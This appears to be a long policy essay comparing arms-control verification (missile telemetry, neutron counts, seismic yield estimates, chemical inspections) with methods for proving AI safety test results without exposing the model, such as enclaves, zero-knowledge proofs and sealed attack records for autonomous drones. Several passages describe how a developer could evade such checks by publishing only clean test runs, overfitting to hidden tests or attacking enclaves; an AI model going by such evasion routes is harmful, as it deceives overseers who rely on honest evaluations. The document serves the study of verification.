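Acceleration reveals the load because a rocket gains less speed when it carries more. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, the speed gained by one stage is

Δ*v* = *u* ln[(*m*₁ + *P*)/(*m*₂ + *P*)]

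where *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the stage's mass with and without fuel, and *P* is everything it carries. Take an invented stage that weighs 10 tonnes full and 1 tonne empty, with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second. It gains 5.1 kilometres a second with a load of 1 tonne, but only 4.2 with 2 tonnes. An analyst who knows the rocket can work backwards from the speed to the load. A cheat could fly every test with a light load, but would then have to rely in war on a missile it had never tested with a heavy one.

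The two countries could still hide much of what happened at the end of the flight. They could encrypt the signals from the front section after it separated, on up to two tests a year of one existing missile type. They did not have to explain the signals from the *re-entry vehicle*, the shell that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. While hot gas around this vehicle blocked its radio, it could store its measurements on board, and the testing country handed over any recording it recovered. Where possible, the vehicle also had to broadcast measurements from before and after the blackout, which helped the other country check that the recording was genuine.

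Neither country's public received the other's missile-test data. Under the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, an annex to START, only the country that had supplied the data could release it, unless the two agreed otherwise. Soviet and later Russian officers could therefore study American missile tests in more detail than the American public could.

### Fewer recordings under New START

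New START, which took effect in 2011, kept only part of the earlier exchange of missile-test data. Russia had objected that equal rules now exposed it more, because it was developing new missiles while the United States was occasionally testing old ones. The two countries agreed to share data from an equal number of launches, up to five a year each. The *New START Annex on Telemetry* allowed each country to encrypt or otherwise block the signals from any launch whose data it did not intend to share, and excluded data from re-entry vehicles.

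New START did not limit throw-weight, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the United States did not need telemetry to verify the treaty. Exchanging it was mainly a way to build confidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange* reported that the United States and Russia agreed to share data on one launch each from 2012. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, complained that Russia would probably offer flights of ageing missiles rather than new ones. The complaint was fair, because a country that chooses which launch to share can leave out the revealing ones, just as the holder of an AI system can run ten test campaigns and show only the clean one.

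Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. Inside Defense quoted the State Department as saying that Russia had refused to meet to agree on the next telemetry exchange, and that the United States would not provide telemetry unilaterally. The treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) note in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that this left the two countries without a bilateral limit on long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades.

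A replacement does not look close. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China, which President Trump wants to include, has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

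### Counting warheads through a closed canister

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, a missile with three warheads, but not the SS-25, which had one warhead and a longer range. The Soviet Union planned to station SS-25s at former SS-20 bases, in sealed canisters that could have concealed either missile. American inspectors had to check that each canister held an SS-25.

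Plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, which pass through a canister wall. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how the inspectors used them:

1. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured the neutrons from both kinds of missile at two Soviet bases. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark.
2. At later inspections, the Americans set up their detector outside each canister. The escorts watched, and both sides recorded the data.
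3. If the reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile passed.
4. If it was not, the Soviets had to open the canister and let the inspectors look.
5. Even if every missile passed, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

The wide margin did little harm, since three similar warheads should give off about three times as many neutrons as one. It also meant inspectors didn't need precise readings, which might have revealed more about the warhead's design. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a Sandia National Labs conference paper, notes that this was the treaty's only check on nuclear components.

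The host also had to trust the detector. For START, the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* required inspectors to give the host one of nearly every item in their detector sets, to examine or buy, before they first used the equipment. The host's engineers could then check whether the equipment measured more than it was supposed to.

Opening a canister at random guarded against a cheat who had found a way to block the neutrons. If a base hid an SS-20 in one of nine canisters, a single random opening would find it only 11% of the time. Ten such visits to bases cheating in the same way would give inspectors about a 69% chance of finding at least one.

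Checks like these could still cause disputes and delays. In March 1990, a dispute held up a shipment from the missile factory at Votkinsk, where American monitors were stationed outside. The Moscow Times (2015) recounts that the factory faced fines from the Soviet Defence Ministry for late delivery. Its managers told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, only half-jokingly, whether they would help pay. The American commander asked the managers to "pop the lid" of the canister so his team could see the missile, which was the treaty's next best option after a scan.

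### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1974 the two countries agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a *yield*, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons. They planned to check this mainly with seismographs. An explosion that size shows up on instruments all over the world, but its exact yield is harder to determine. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general formula:

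*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + correction

*M* is the strength of the seismic waves, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* come from past explosions of known size. The correction accounts for the rock under each test site. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens the waves, so an explosion of the same size in Kazakhstan looks bigger. In 1965 an American test in Alaska had a yield of 80 kilotons, but the formula based on Nevada tests gave 300. The same proportional error at a Soviet site would have made a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of more than 500.

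Even with the right correction, readings vary, so if a country carried out 20 tests at exactly the limit, about ten would appear to exceed it. After applying the best estimate of the correction, van der Vink and Paine found that a few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but all were within the range expected if the Soviet Union had complied. In 1984 the Reagan administration had nevertheless said that the Soviets had "likely" violated the treaty (The Moscow Times, 2018).

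The administration wanted to measure Soviet nuclear tests on site with an instrument called CORRTEX. Technicians bury a cable in a second hole, roughly 50 feet from the bomb. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, explains that the shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, and that the speed at which this happens gives the yield. Inspectors can therefore measure the explosion without opening the bomb.

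The Soviets needed a reason to accept American equipment at their test site, so in December 1987 the two sides agreed to try out their methods together in a *Joint Verification Experiment*. The Americans exploded a device in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviets exploded one near Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, that September. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), each side's specialists would measure the yield at the other's site, and the two sides would discuss the results.

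The experiment tested the measuring methods but did not settle whether the Soviets had broken the limit in the past. It also made the two groups of weapons scientists less suspicious of each other. The leader of the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada considered the contact with American physicists more important than the procedures, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. But the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) records that both delegations included intelligence agents and the Soviet visitors caused tension among workers at the site.

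The US Senate unanimously approved the 1974 treaty in September 1990, with new verification rules. Van der Vink and Paine doubt that measurement was ever the main obstacle. They argue that opponents of a full test ban exaggerated the uncertainties because they wanted to keep testing. A government that demands better verification may not want an agreement at all. Paine worked for an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and their article openly criticises American policy, but its seismic evidence is strong.

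### Managed access at chemical sites

Missile inspectors generally knew which object they wanted to examine, but inspectors looking for chemical weapons may have to search a whole factory or military base, where they could also see commercial secrets or unrelated weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore provides for *managed access*, which lets the host cover or withhold sensitive items but requires it to answer the inspectors' question another way.

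Any member can ask for a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member state. The host cannot refuse, although three-quarters of the convention's executive council can stop a request that it considers abusive. The inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body, and bring their own approved equipment. During a challenge inspection, the host may:

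- remove secret papers and cover equipment
- log off computers
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether particular banned chemicals, or traces of them, are present
- have the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to enter rather than search them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to the most sensitive areas

Suppose the inspectors suspect that a hangar contains nerve agent, and the air force wants to keep a new aircraft inside it secret. The air force could cover the aircraft and let an inspector take samples from the floor. The inspectors would learn whether the samples contained nerve agent but nothing about the aircraft. If the air force refused access to part of the hangar, it would have to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden was there.

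Managed access is a sensible compromise, but no member appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, so there is little evidence of how well it works in one. The OPCW routinely inspects declared chemical plants, with protections for confidential information. It also verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members declared, the last of which the United States finished destroying in 2023.

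Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons, but inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. Investigators from the OPCW, the body that oversees the convention, later concluded that Syrian forces had carried out several chemical attacks after joining. In 2021 the other members imposed a mild penalty by suspending Syria's voting rights.

### Demonstrations under the Vienna Document

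European states also show one another new weapons. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information about military exercises and to invite observers to some of them. That agreement led to the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments that 57 states in Europe, Central Asia and North America now share. The first of these states to deploy a new type of major weapon, such as a tank or combat aircraft, in the area the document covers is supposed to demonstrate it to the others within a year.

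The demonstration tests little more than whether the weapon exists and is of the declared type. The host decides what the visitors see, so it can hide the electronics and software. Visitors can photograph a gun barrel or count the wheels to help them recognise the same vehicle later, but they cannot find out how often it breaks down or hits the wrong target.

A dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, showed that displaying a weapon does little to establish what it can do. The United States accused Russia of testing the missile beyond the ranges that the INF Treaty permitted. In January 2019, Russia showed foreign officers the missile's launcher and launch tube and gave its range as 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, arguing correctly that a static display could not prove how far a missile flies. The United States left the treaty that August.

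The Vienna Document relies on consultation to resolve disputes. In February 2022, Ukraine used the document's procedures to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering near the border. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed and invaded later that month.

### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. Members are supposed to exchange yearly declarations, but many don't submit them. A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

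The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built a germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit the laboratory. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, after defectors had described the wider programme.

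Inspection would have been hard in any case, because a tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Its operators can sterilise it before inspectors arrive and later grow a new stock from a small sample. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, saying it would do little to catch cheats but could expose commercial secrets and research on defences against germ weapons. This is an example of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

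### Conditions for successful inspection

Baker finds that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control have had no known major failures and detected the few known serious violations. Their true performance may be worse, because an undetected violation would not appear in this record. Weaker systems did fail. Before 1991, for example, international inspectors mostly visited nuclear sites that governments had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb at undeclared sites.

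The successful verification systems gave inspectors something definite to count or measure. The 2002 Moscow Treaty, by contrast, limited deployed warheads without defining them. According to the Congressional Research Service, each side declared the number it wanted to count, and neither could confirm the other's figure. A promise of "reliable" AI likewise gives inspectors nothing definite to measure.

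The best measurements also depended on physical properties that a cheater could not easily change. A missile with three warheads gives off more neutrons than a missile with one, regardless of how its owner labels the canister. Fujimoto and Benz's complaint that AI lacks such a measurement is therefore serious.

States accepted exposure more readily when their rivals were exposed too. To persuade the Soviet Union to admit permanent monitors at its mobile-missile factories, the United States classed its Peacekeeper missile as mobile, although it never deployed the missile that way. This brought an American factory under the same rule. When Russia came to think that the telemetry exchange exposed it more than the United States, it insisted on exchanging less data.

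Lastly, the inspecting side needed enough time to act on what it found. American officials generally considered a treaty verifiable if they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to counter it. By 2010 Russia was adding only six or seven long-range missiles a year to its force, so a few hidden ones would not have changed the balance quickly. Military AI leaves less time to respond, because an army can install new software on thousands of drones faster than diplomats can arrange a visit.

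### Why safety is harder to inspect

Arms-control inspectors mostly established how many weapons a country had, what type they were, or whether they stayed below a limit. They rarely checked whether a weapon was safe or did what its operator intended. Neutron measurements, for example, would not have distinguished an SS-25 missile that was liable to explode on its launcher from a sound one.

START telemetry came closest to providing the list of trials and failures that an outsider needs to check a safety claim. It covered nearly every test flight, including the failures, so a country that kept all the tapes could count the flights on which a stage had failed and often see when the trouble began. Two nuclear rivals exchanged these records for 15 years, so it is hard to argue that no armed force could ever share complete test results.

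The comparison is limited because START protected data from the last part of the flight, when the warhead approached its target. Outsiders most need to see that part of an AI weapon's flight, because that is when the software may lock on to the wrong vehicle.

The incentives to cheat also differ. A country trying to evade a throw-weight limit had to make its missile look weaker than it was, so it gave up realistic tests. The maker of an unsafe drone wants to make it look better than it is, and can do so by choosing easy tests and running the realistic ones in private.

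The nuclear-test limit resembled a safety claim in one respect, because it allowed for error. Engineers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the agreement tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, under what negotiators called the "whoops" clause. Seismographs abroad picked up every explosion near the limit, so each side could count the other's apparent breaches for itself. By contrast, when a drone locks on to a civilian vehicle and the operator stops it in time, the only record is probably in the holder's own files.

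## Technical methods for proving a test result without revealing the system

American inspectors could check a Soviet missile through its canister because a crude neutron reading was enough to tell three warheads from one. Confirming that an object is a genuine warhead, or that software rarely mistakes a bus for a tank, takes far more data, which the inspected country has good reason to withhold. Engineers and cryptographers have been looking since about 1990 for ways to check such data without seeing it. If their methods work, outsiders can examine the evidence for a safety claim without learning anything an enemy could use, and secrecy would no longer force them to rely on trust alone.

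### The problem of trusting the box

An *information barrier* is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed output, usually a green or red light. A typical one records the gamma rays from a sealed container, compares them with a recording from a genuine warhead, and turns on the green light if they match.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains that the host needs to know that the information barrier leaks nothing, and the inspector needs to know that it has no hidden switch for producing a passing result. The inspector might want to take it apart afterwards, but this would alarm the host because the barrier has just held the secret. Kütt and Glaser wrote that no barrier had satisfied both sides after almost thirty years of development. The UK government's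 *Presentation on the UK Norway Initiative on nuclear warhead dismantlement verification* warns that a barrier is useful only to the extent that the parties trust it.

Modern processors have billions of transistors, too many and too small for anyone to inspect. Kütt and Glaser therefore built their barrier around an Apple IIe home computer, whose processor dates from the 1970s and has about 4,200 transistors. It is hard to believe that anyone sabotaged that chip at the time to cheat a future arms inspection. The machine could detect subtle differences between radioactive sources in two or three minutes.

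In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) replaced the computer with a circuit of about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, each big enough to X-ray or test on a bench. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal, and the inspector reads a neutron count from a row of lights. In the laboratory, the circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. The researchers concede that someone could still substitute a doctored part, and that they have not dealt with the detector, the cables or the power supply.

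### A warhead check that measures nothing secret

A zero-knowledge proof keeps secrets out of the inspector's measurement. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) illustrates the idea with marbles. Alice wants to convince Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob checks that the totals are equal. He cannot tell how many marbles came from the bags. If Alice rigged one pair to hide a difference between the bags, there is only a one in ten chance that Bob left that pair uncounted.

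The same three scientists published a version for real warheads in *Nature* in 2014. It uses tubes of gel full of tiny droplets, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the detectors have no electronics to tamper with. The check works like this:

1. The host and the inspector agree on a total, say 1,200 bubbles, that every detector should show at the end.
2. The host, working alone, calculates how many bubbles each detector would gain behind a genuine warhead and preloads the difference. A detector that should gain 700 starts with 500.
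3. The host presents several items, including a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine, and one preloaded set of detectors for each item. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind which item.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each item, and the new bubbles add to the preloaded ones.
5. If every item matches the reference, every detector shows about 1,200 bubbles, as if nothing had stood in the beam. The inspector could have predicted this flat reading, so it gives away nothing about the design.

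A host with a fake warhead could preload one set of detectors to match the fake, but the inspector might put that set behind the genuine warhead. With one fake and one genuine warhead, the cheating goes undetected half the time in a single round. After five rounds, the inspector's confidence reaches 95% (Glaser 2015).

Two years later, *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reported a trial of the method at Princeton, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. The researchers hid the cubes under a hood, put seven detectors behind them and added up ten exposures. An arrangement identical to the reference gave a flat reading, within the expected random scatter. The test clearly detected three altered arrangements: one reversed from left to right, one with an extra steel cube and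 one with a steel cube missing. The result for a fourth, with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was marginal. A genuine item would produce a reading that uneven about 1.3% of the time, so the inspector would probably want another test.

The team also calculated how often a cheat would escape. Suppose there are *n* items in all, and a mismatched item and detector set pass with probability β. The host's best strategy is to present *n* − 1 fakes with matching preloads, and its chance of escaping one round is at most

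1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*)

With ten items and β = 0.1, that is 19%. Three independent rounds would cut it to under 1%. But the experiment used only one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, reviewed the 2014 proposal. They liked the inspector's last-minute choice of detectors but were less sure about the rest. They pointed out that the check shows only that the items are alike, so without a trusted reference, the items could all be empty containers. A failed match also exposes part of the preload, and so part of the design, even if the cause was only a badly aligned detector. Small misalignments could leak information gradually over many inspections. While a computer can repeat a digital check in seconds, each neutron measurement might take hours.

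### One software test, from commitment to verdict

Software has an advantage over warheads here because two copies of a file can be identical. A *commitment* is a short digital fingerprint, published in advance, that later shows whether anyone has changed a file or a test plan. A standard formula turns the file into a string, typically of 64 characters. Changing a single number in an AI model produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. If the contents are easy to guess, as with a short test plan, the holder first adds a long random number to the file so that outsiders cannot test their guesses.

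Take the earlier invented claim about version 4.2 of a drone's software, now counted per vehicle instead of per attack: in daylight over open farmland, it wrongly flags no more than 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000. Recent proposals for testing secret models could be combined into a check like this:

1. The holder publishes fingerprints of the software and of the complete test plan. The plan calls for 10,000 photographs of civilian vehicles, and the software passes if it flags no more than four of them.
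2. The inspector has collected 10,300 photographs, which the holder has never seen, and publishes a fingerprint of the collection. The holder picks 300 at random to look at, to make sure that they match the plan. If 1% of the collection did not, this sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one bad photograph. The inspector then removes the 300.
3. Both sides load their files into a machine that neither can read or alter. The machine recalculates the fingerprints and stops if any file has changed.
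4. The machine runs the software on the remaining 10,000 photographs. Say it flags three. The machine deletes the individual answers and issues a signed statement containing the fingerprints and the word "pass".
5. The statement goes into a public log that nobody can edit.
6. Months later, an inspector compares the fingerprint of the software in a fielded drone with the one in the log.

Software with a true rate of 1 flag per 1,000 civilian vehicles would flag ten of the photographs on average, and would have about a 3% chance of flagging four or fewer. The pass therefore supports the holder's claim at better than 95% confidence. To pass reliably, the software needs a true rate well below the claimed one. At 1 in 5,000, it would pass about 95% of the time.

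The holder commits to a version of the software before seeing any of the photographs, so it cannot train the software to pass. For a test in a simulator, the inspector could supply a random number instead of photographs, and the simulator would use it to generate the weather, terrain and traffic.

The log should include failed and abandoned runs, so that the holder cannot report only the one test campaign that went well. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) mentions a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the one that scored best. A holder could still run practice tests in private, but not with the inspector's photographs.

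All this depends on the machine in the third step. There are two main ways to provide one, or to do without it.

### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a list of fingerprints of the software running inside the enclave. Anyone can check the signature on this list, called an *attestation*, against the manufacturer's certificates. The holder and the inspector would each check the attestation before sending in their files.

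Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The enclave had no graphics chip and managed fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip outside it. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip, about 48 times as much, mostly because the enclave used an ordinary processor. They also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave. The compressed model scored 51% on a test of general knowledge, against 59% for the uncompressed model on the graphics chip.

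Newer graphics chips also have enclaves. In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported using one to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, on secret prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangerous subjects. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and Google's staff did not see them. The evaluators, from a research institute called AVERI, ran the test without seeing the model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. The team cites an Nvidia figure of less than 5% for the extra computing time. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the hardware.

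This was a real test involving two organisations' secrets, but it still required a lot of trust in Google. Some of the company's code was too hard to rewrite in a form the evaluators could check, so the evaluators accepted it unseen. Google also ran the cloud service and the system that signed and verified the attestation. The enclave would therefore have given little assurance to an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating.

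Model size is becoming less of an obstacle to using enclaves. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggested that a developer could use enclaves to prove to a regulator which safety test it had run and what the result was. According to the paper, the technology's main limitation was that an enclave could not span several graphics chips. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described Nvidia systems that also encrypt the links between chips. The limitation would not affect the recogniser in a small drone, which would fit on one chip.

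Trusting the manufacturer is a bigger problem. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against them. That may be good enough for a parliamentary committee or a close ally. But Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, and a Russian inspector would hardly accept an Intel signature as evidence about an American drone. This is Kütt and Glaser's problem with the box again, in chips with billions of transistors. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which attestation to believe, but the secrets are then only as safe as the weakest enclave.

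### Cryptographic proofs

Alternatively, the holder can run the test on its own computers and attach a mathematical proof that the software with the published fingerprint produced the answers. A program rewrites every step of the model's calculation as an equation and combines the equations into long polynomials. The checker needs to test these at only a few random points, because two different polynomials agree at very few points. If the holder changed even one step, the check would almost certainly fail. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts the chance of error in one such system at about 1 in 10³¹. The checker does not need to have the model or trust the holder's hardware.

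*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first complete demonstration for arbitrary models, using a toolkit called ezkl. The proofs took less than three seconds to check, but producing one for even a small language model took most of an hour. Later systems are far faster. They include Solberg's *Sable* and Anthropic's FlashProve, which the *Sable* paper also describes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, an older system.

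| System | Model | Parameters | Calculation proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl | Small image classifier | 20,000 | One image | 3 seconds |
| ezkl | Small language model | 250,000 | One token | 46 minutes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 7 billion | One run of the model | 6.5 minutes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 1.5 minutes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion | A 1,024-token passage | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch |

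The times are only roughly comparable because the hardware differed. Generating proofs without graphics chips is still slow. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for 16 tokens took about 100 to 530 seconds across various sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Even so, the largest model in the table has about 1.6 million times as many parameters as the language model that South and colleagues were able to handle in 2024.

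The fast systems have limitations that would matter for a weapon. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model. FlashProve hides the model, but by default each proof covers only the one token that follows the passage. Sable also requires a version of the model that calculates entirely in whole numbers, and this version's first choice of token matches the original's only 86% of the time. The proof would not apply to the original, so an army would have to field the whole-number version. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a much quicker method that opens only part of the calculation for inspection, but its proofs include some of the model's parameters.

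For the drone example, even the older proving times are tolerable. ezkl needed 142 seconds per proof for an image-generating network with about a million parameters. At that speed, one machine would need 16 days for 10,000 photographs, and several machines could share the work. Real recognisers are often larger, but they should benefit from the same kind of progress as language models.

The holder does the calculation, so it has to see the inspector's photographs. The first test is still valid because the holder has already committed to the software, but the inspector can't safely reuse the photographs. The holder also won't want to publish 10,000 separate answers, since they would show an enemy which vehicles fool the software. South and colleagues describe a further proof that adds up the answers and reveals only the total, though it requires more computation.

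Rivals should like that a published digital proof convinces anyone who checks it, including a parliament or a hostile government that took no part in the exchange. Marleau and colleagues note that in a classic zero-knowledge exchange, by contrast, the inspector cannot pass on their conviction, because a third party can't rule out that the inspector invented the whole conversation.

### Weak points in the protocol

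South and colleagues acknowledge that a verified test result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The pass in the example applies only to photographs of vehicles on farmland in daylight. It would still be mathematically valid if the drone were useless in towns or under jamming, or if its crew approved every target without looking. A person also has to judge whether the truck in each photograph was civilian, and no proof can confirm that judgment. A live flight cannot take place inside an enclave, so these methods suit the part of a test that already runs on a computer.

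Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves, including ones that extract secrets from side effects of the chip's operation and ones that interfere with its memory. They propose withdrawing trust from an enclave's software when researchers find such a flaw, but attackers may already have stolen the secrets by then. A state that keeps the machine in its own building also has far more time to attack it than an ordinary criminal would. Cryptographic proofs avoid the risk of hardware attacks but depend on correct programs. According to Solberg, Anthropic has computer-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is secure but has only tested the programs that carry it out.

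Even one-word answers can reveal information about the system if the inspector can ask enough questions. An inspector could submit separate batches of photographs taken in fog, in snow and at dusk to find out in which conditions the drone fails. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among a million. If the machine reports the number of flags instead, two runs that differ by a single photograph can reveal how the software handled it. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance on how many tests to run and what mix of pictures to use.

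Repeated testing also leaks information about the test to the holder. A holder that tests every monthly update on the same hidden photographs will gradually learn which changes improve the score, and may end up with software that does well on those photographs but not on others. The inspector can slow this down by replacing some of the photographs each time.

The last step of the protocol, confirming that the fielded drone runs the tested software, is probably the hardest. *Attestable Audit* (2026) shows how this can work on a server. The machine calculates the fingerprint of the model it has loaded and includes it in its signed attestation, so a user can link the model to its test score. A drone would need a chip that can do the same, because without one, altered software could report the old fingerprint. Compressing the model to fit the drone's computer also changes its fingerprint. An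 enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the original, but not that it makes the same mistakes, so testers have to use the compressed version.

Spot checks would help. If one drone in ten ran different software, checking 30 at random would find at least one of them about 96% of the time. But the army could load something else after the inspectors left. Schnabl and colleagues imagine the operator of a self-driving car proving in court that the model driving during an accident was the one auditors had tested. An army could do the same after a strike if it kept sealed records of each attack. No army appears to have let outsiders check the software of a fielded weapon in this way.

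## Whether a treaty on autonomous weapons could be checked

Suppose an army has two drones that differ only in their software. One waits for its operator's command before it attacks, and the other chooses a vehicle and attacks by itself. A technician with a laptop could turn either into the other within minutes. A treaty that banned autonomous weapons but allowed remotely controlled ones would permit the first drone and forbid the second.

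Sceptics conclude that nobody could verify a treaty on autonomous weapons. Inspectors could photograph and X-ray an autonomous drone and a human-controlled one without finding a difference. Reading the software might reveal one, but armed forces would consider that far too intrusive, and they could load another version as soon as the inspectors left. An American commission on AI and national security called arms control for these weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for ways to verify it.

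In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Altmann (2024) quotes the commission and largely agrees with it about inspections before use. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, since inspectors could look for bomb bays and guns, but around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon. He thinks inspectors should instead check after each attack whether a person ordered it.

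### Sealed records of each attack

Altmann first set out this idea with a fellow physicist. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed recorders called "glass boxes", whose hardware and software every member of the treaty would know. With Altmann's later additions, the scheme works like this:

1. Both the weapon and the operator's console carry a glass box, and the army registers the weapon with an international inspection body.
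2. During an attack, the console saves what the operator saw, the commands, the identities of the operator and the responsible commander, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. The console's glass box stores a time stamp and a digital fingerprint of this file, a commitment like those used in software tests. The army keeps the file.
4. The weapon's glass box records when the weapon fired and a fingerprint of the weapon's own data. It also receives the console's fingerprint over the radio link, which shows that the two were in contact.
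5. Inspectors collect the fingerprints during visits or over a secure connection.
6. Months later, they choose some attacks, at random or because something looked suspicious, and ask for the files. They recalculate the fingerprints to make sure that nobody has altered the files, and check that the command came before the shot.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the files instead of opening every one. If 1% of the recorded attacks lacked a human command, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such attack.

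That calculation covers only recorded attacks, and a country that wanted to cheat would leave the glass box off some drones. Inspectors could compare the number of registered drones with the number still in storage and the number of recorded attacks. The wreckage of an unregistered drone would also be strong evidence of cheating. But Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones, which would make counting them difficult. Altmann expects the equipment to cost very little compared with the weapons, which is plausible for a large aircraft but less certain for a cheap drone that flies once.

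Loitering munitions such as the HX-2 are harder to check because they destroy themselves. Altmann would have them send their data to the control station just before the attack, and the station would calculate both fingerprints. Inspectors would then have no independent record from the weapon itself. Jamming could also cut the link at that moment, and resistance to jamming is a major reason for letting a drone finish an attack alone. Altmann acknowledges that engineers still have to devise rules for such weapons and study how an army might cheat.

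### Finding out what the AI can command

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful about inspections before use. A drone has separate subsystems for functions such as navigation, communications and firing, and inspectors do not need to see all of them to learn what can fire the weapon.

Mittelsteadt would divide the drone into *quarantine zones*, which stay secret, and *verification zones*, which inspectors can examine. Inspectors would assume that any quarantine zone may contain AI. The firing subsystem would be in a verification zone, behind a small program that controls which commands reach it. This checkpoint might accept target coordinates from a secret navigation program but accept an order to fire only from the operator. Inspectors would read the checkpoint's code and trace where its commands come from.

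This method could distinguish the two drones if their makers had built them with such a checkpoint. Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide this way. The method also suits a drone that launches missiles better than one that attacks by flying into its target, because steering the second kind is part of the attack. For that kind, the checkpoint might have to control whether the warhead is armed. Even a perfect checkpoint would not show whether the order to fire came from a person or from another computer at the other end of the radio link.

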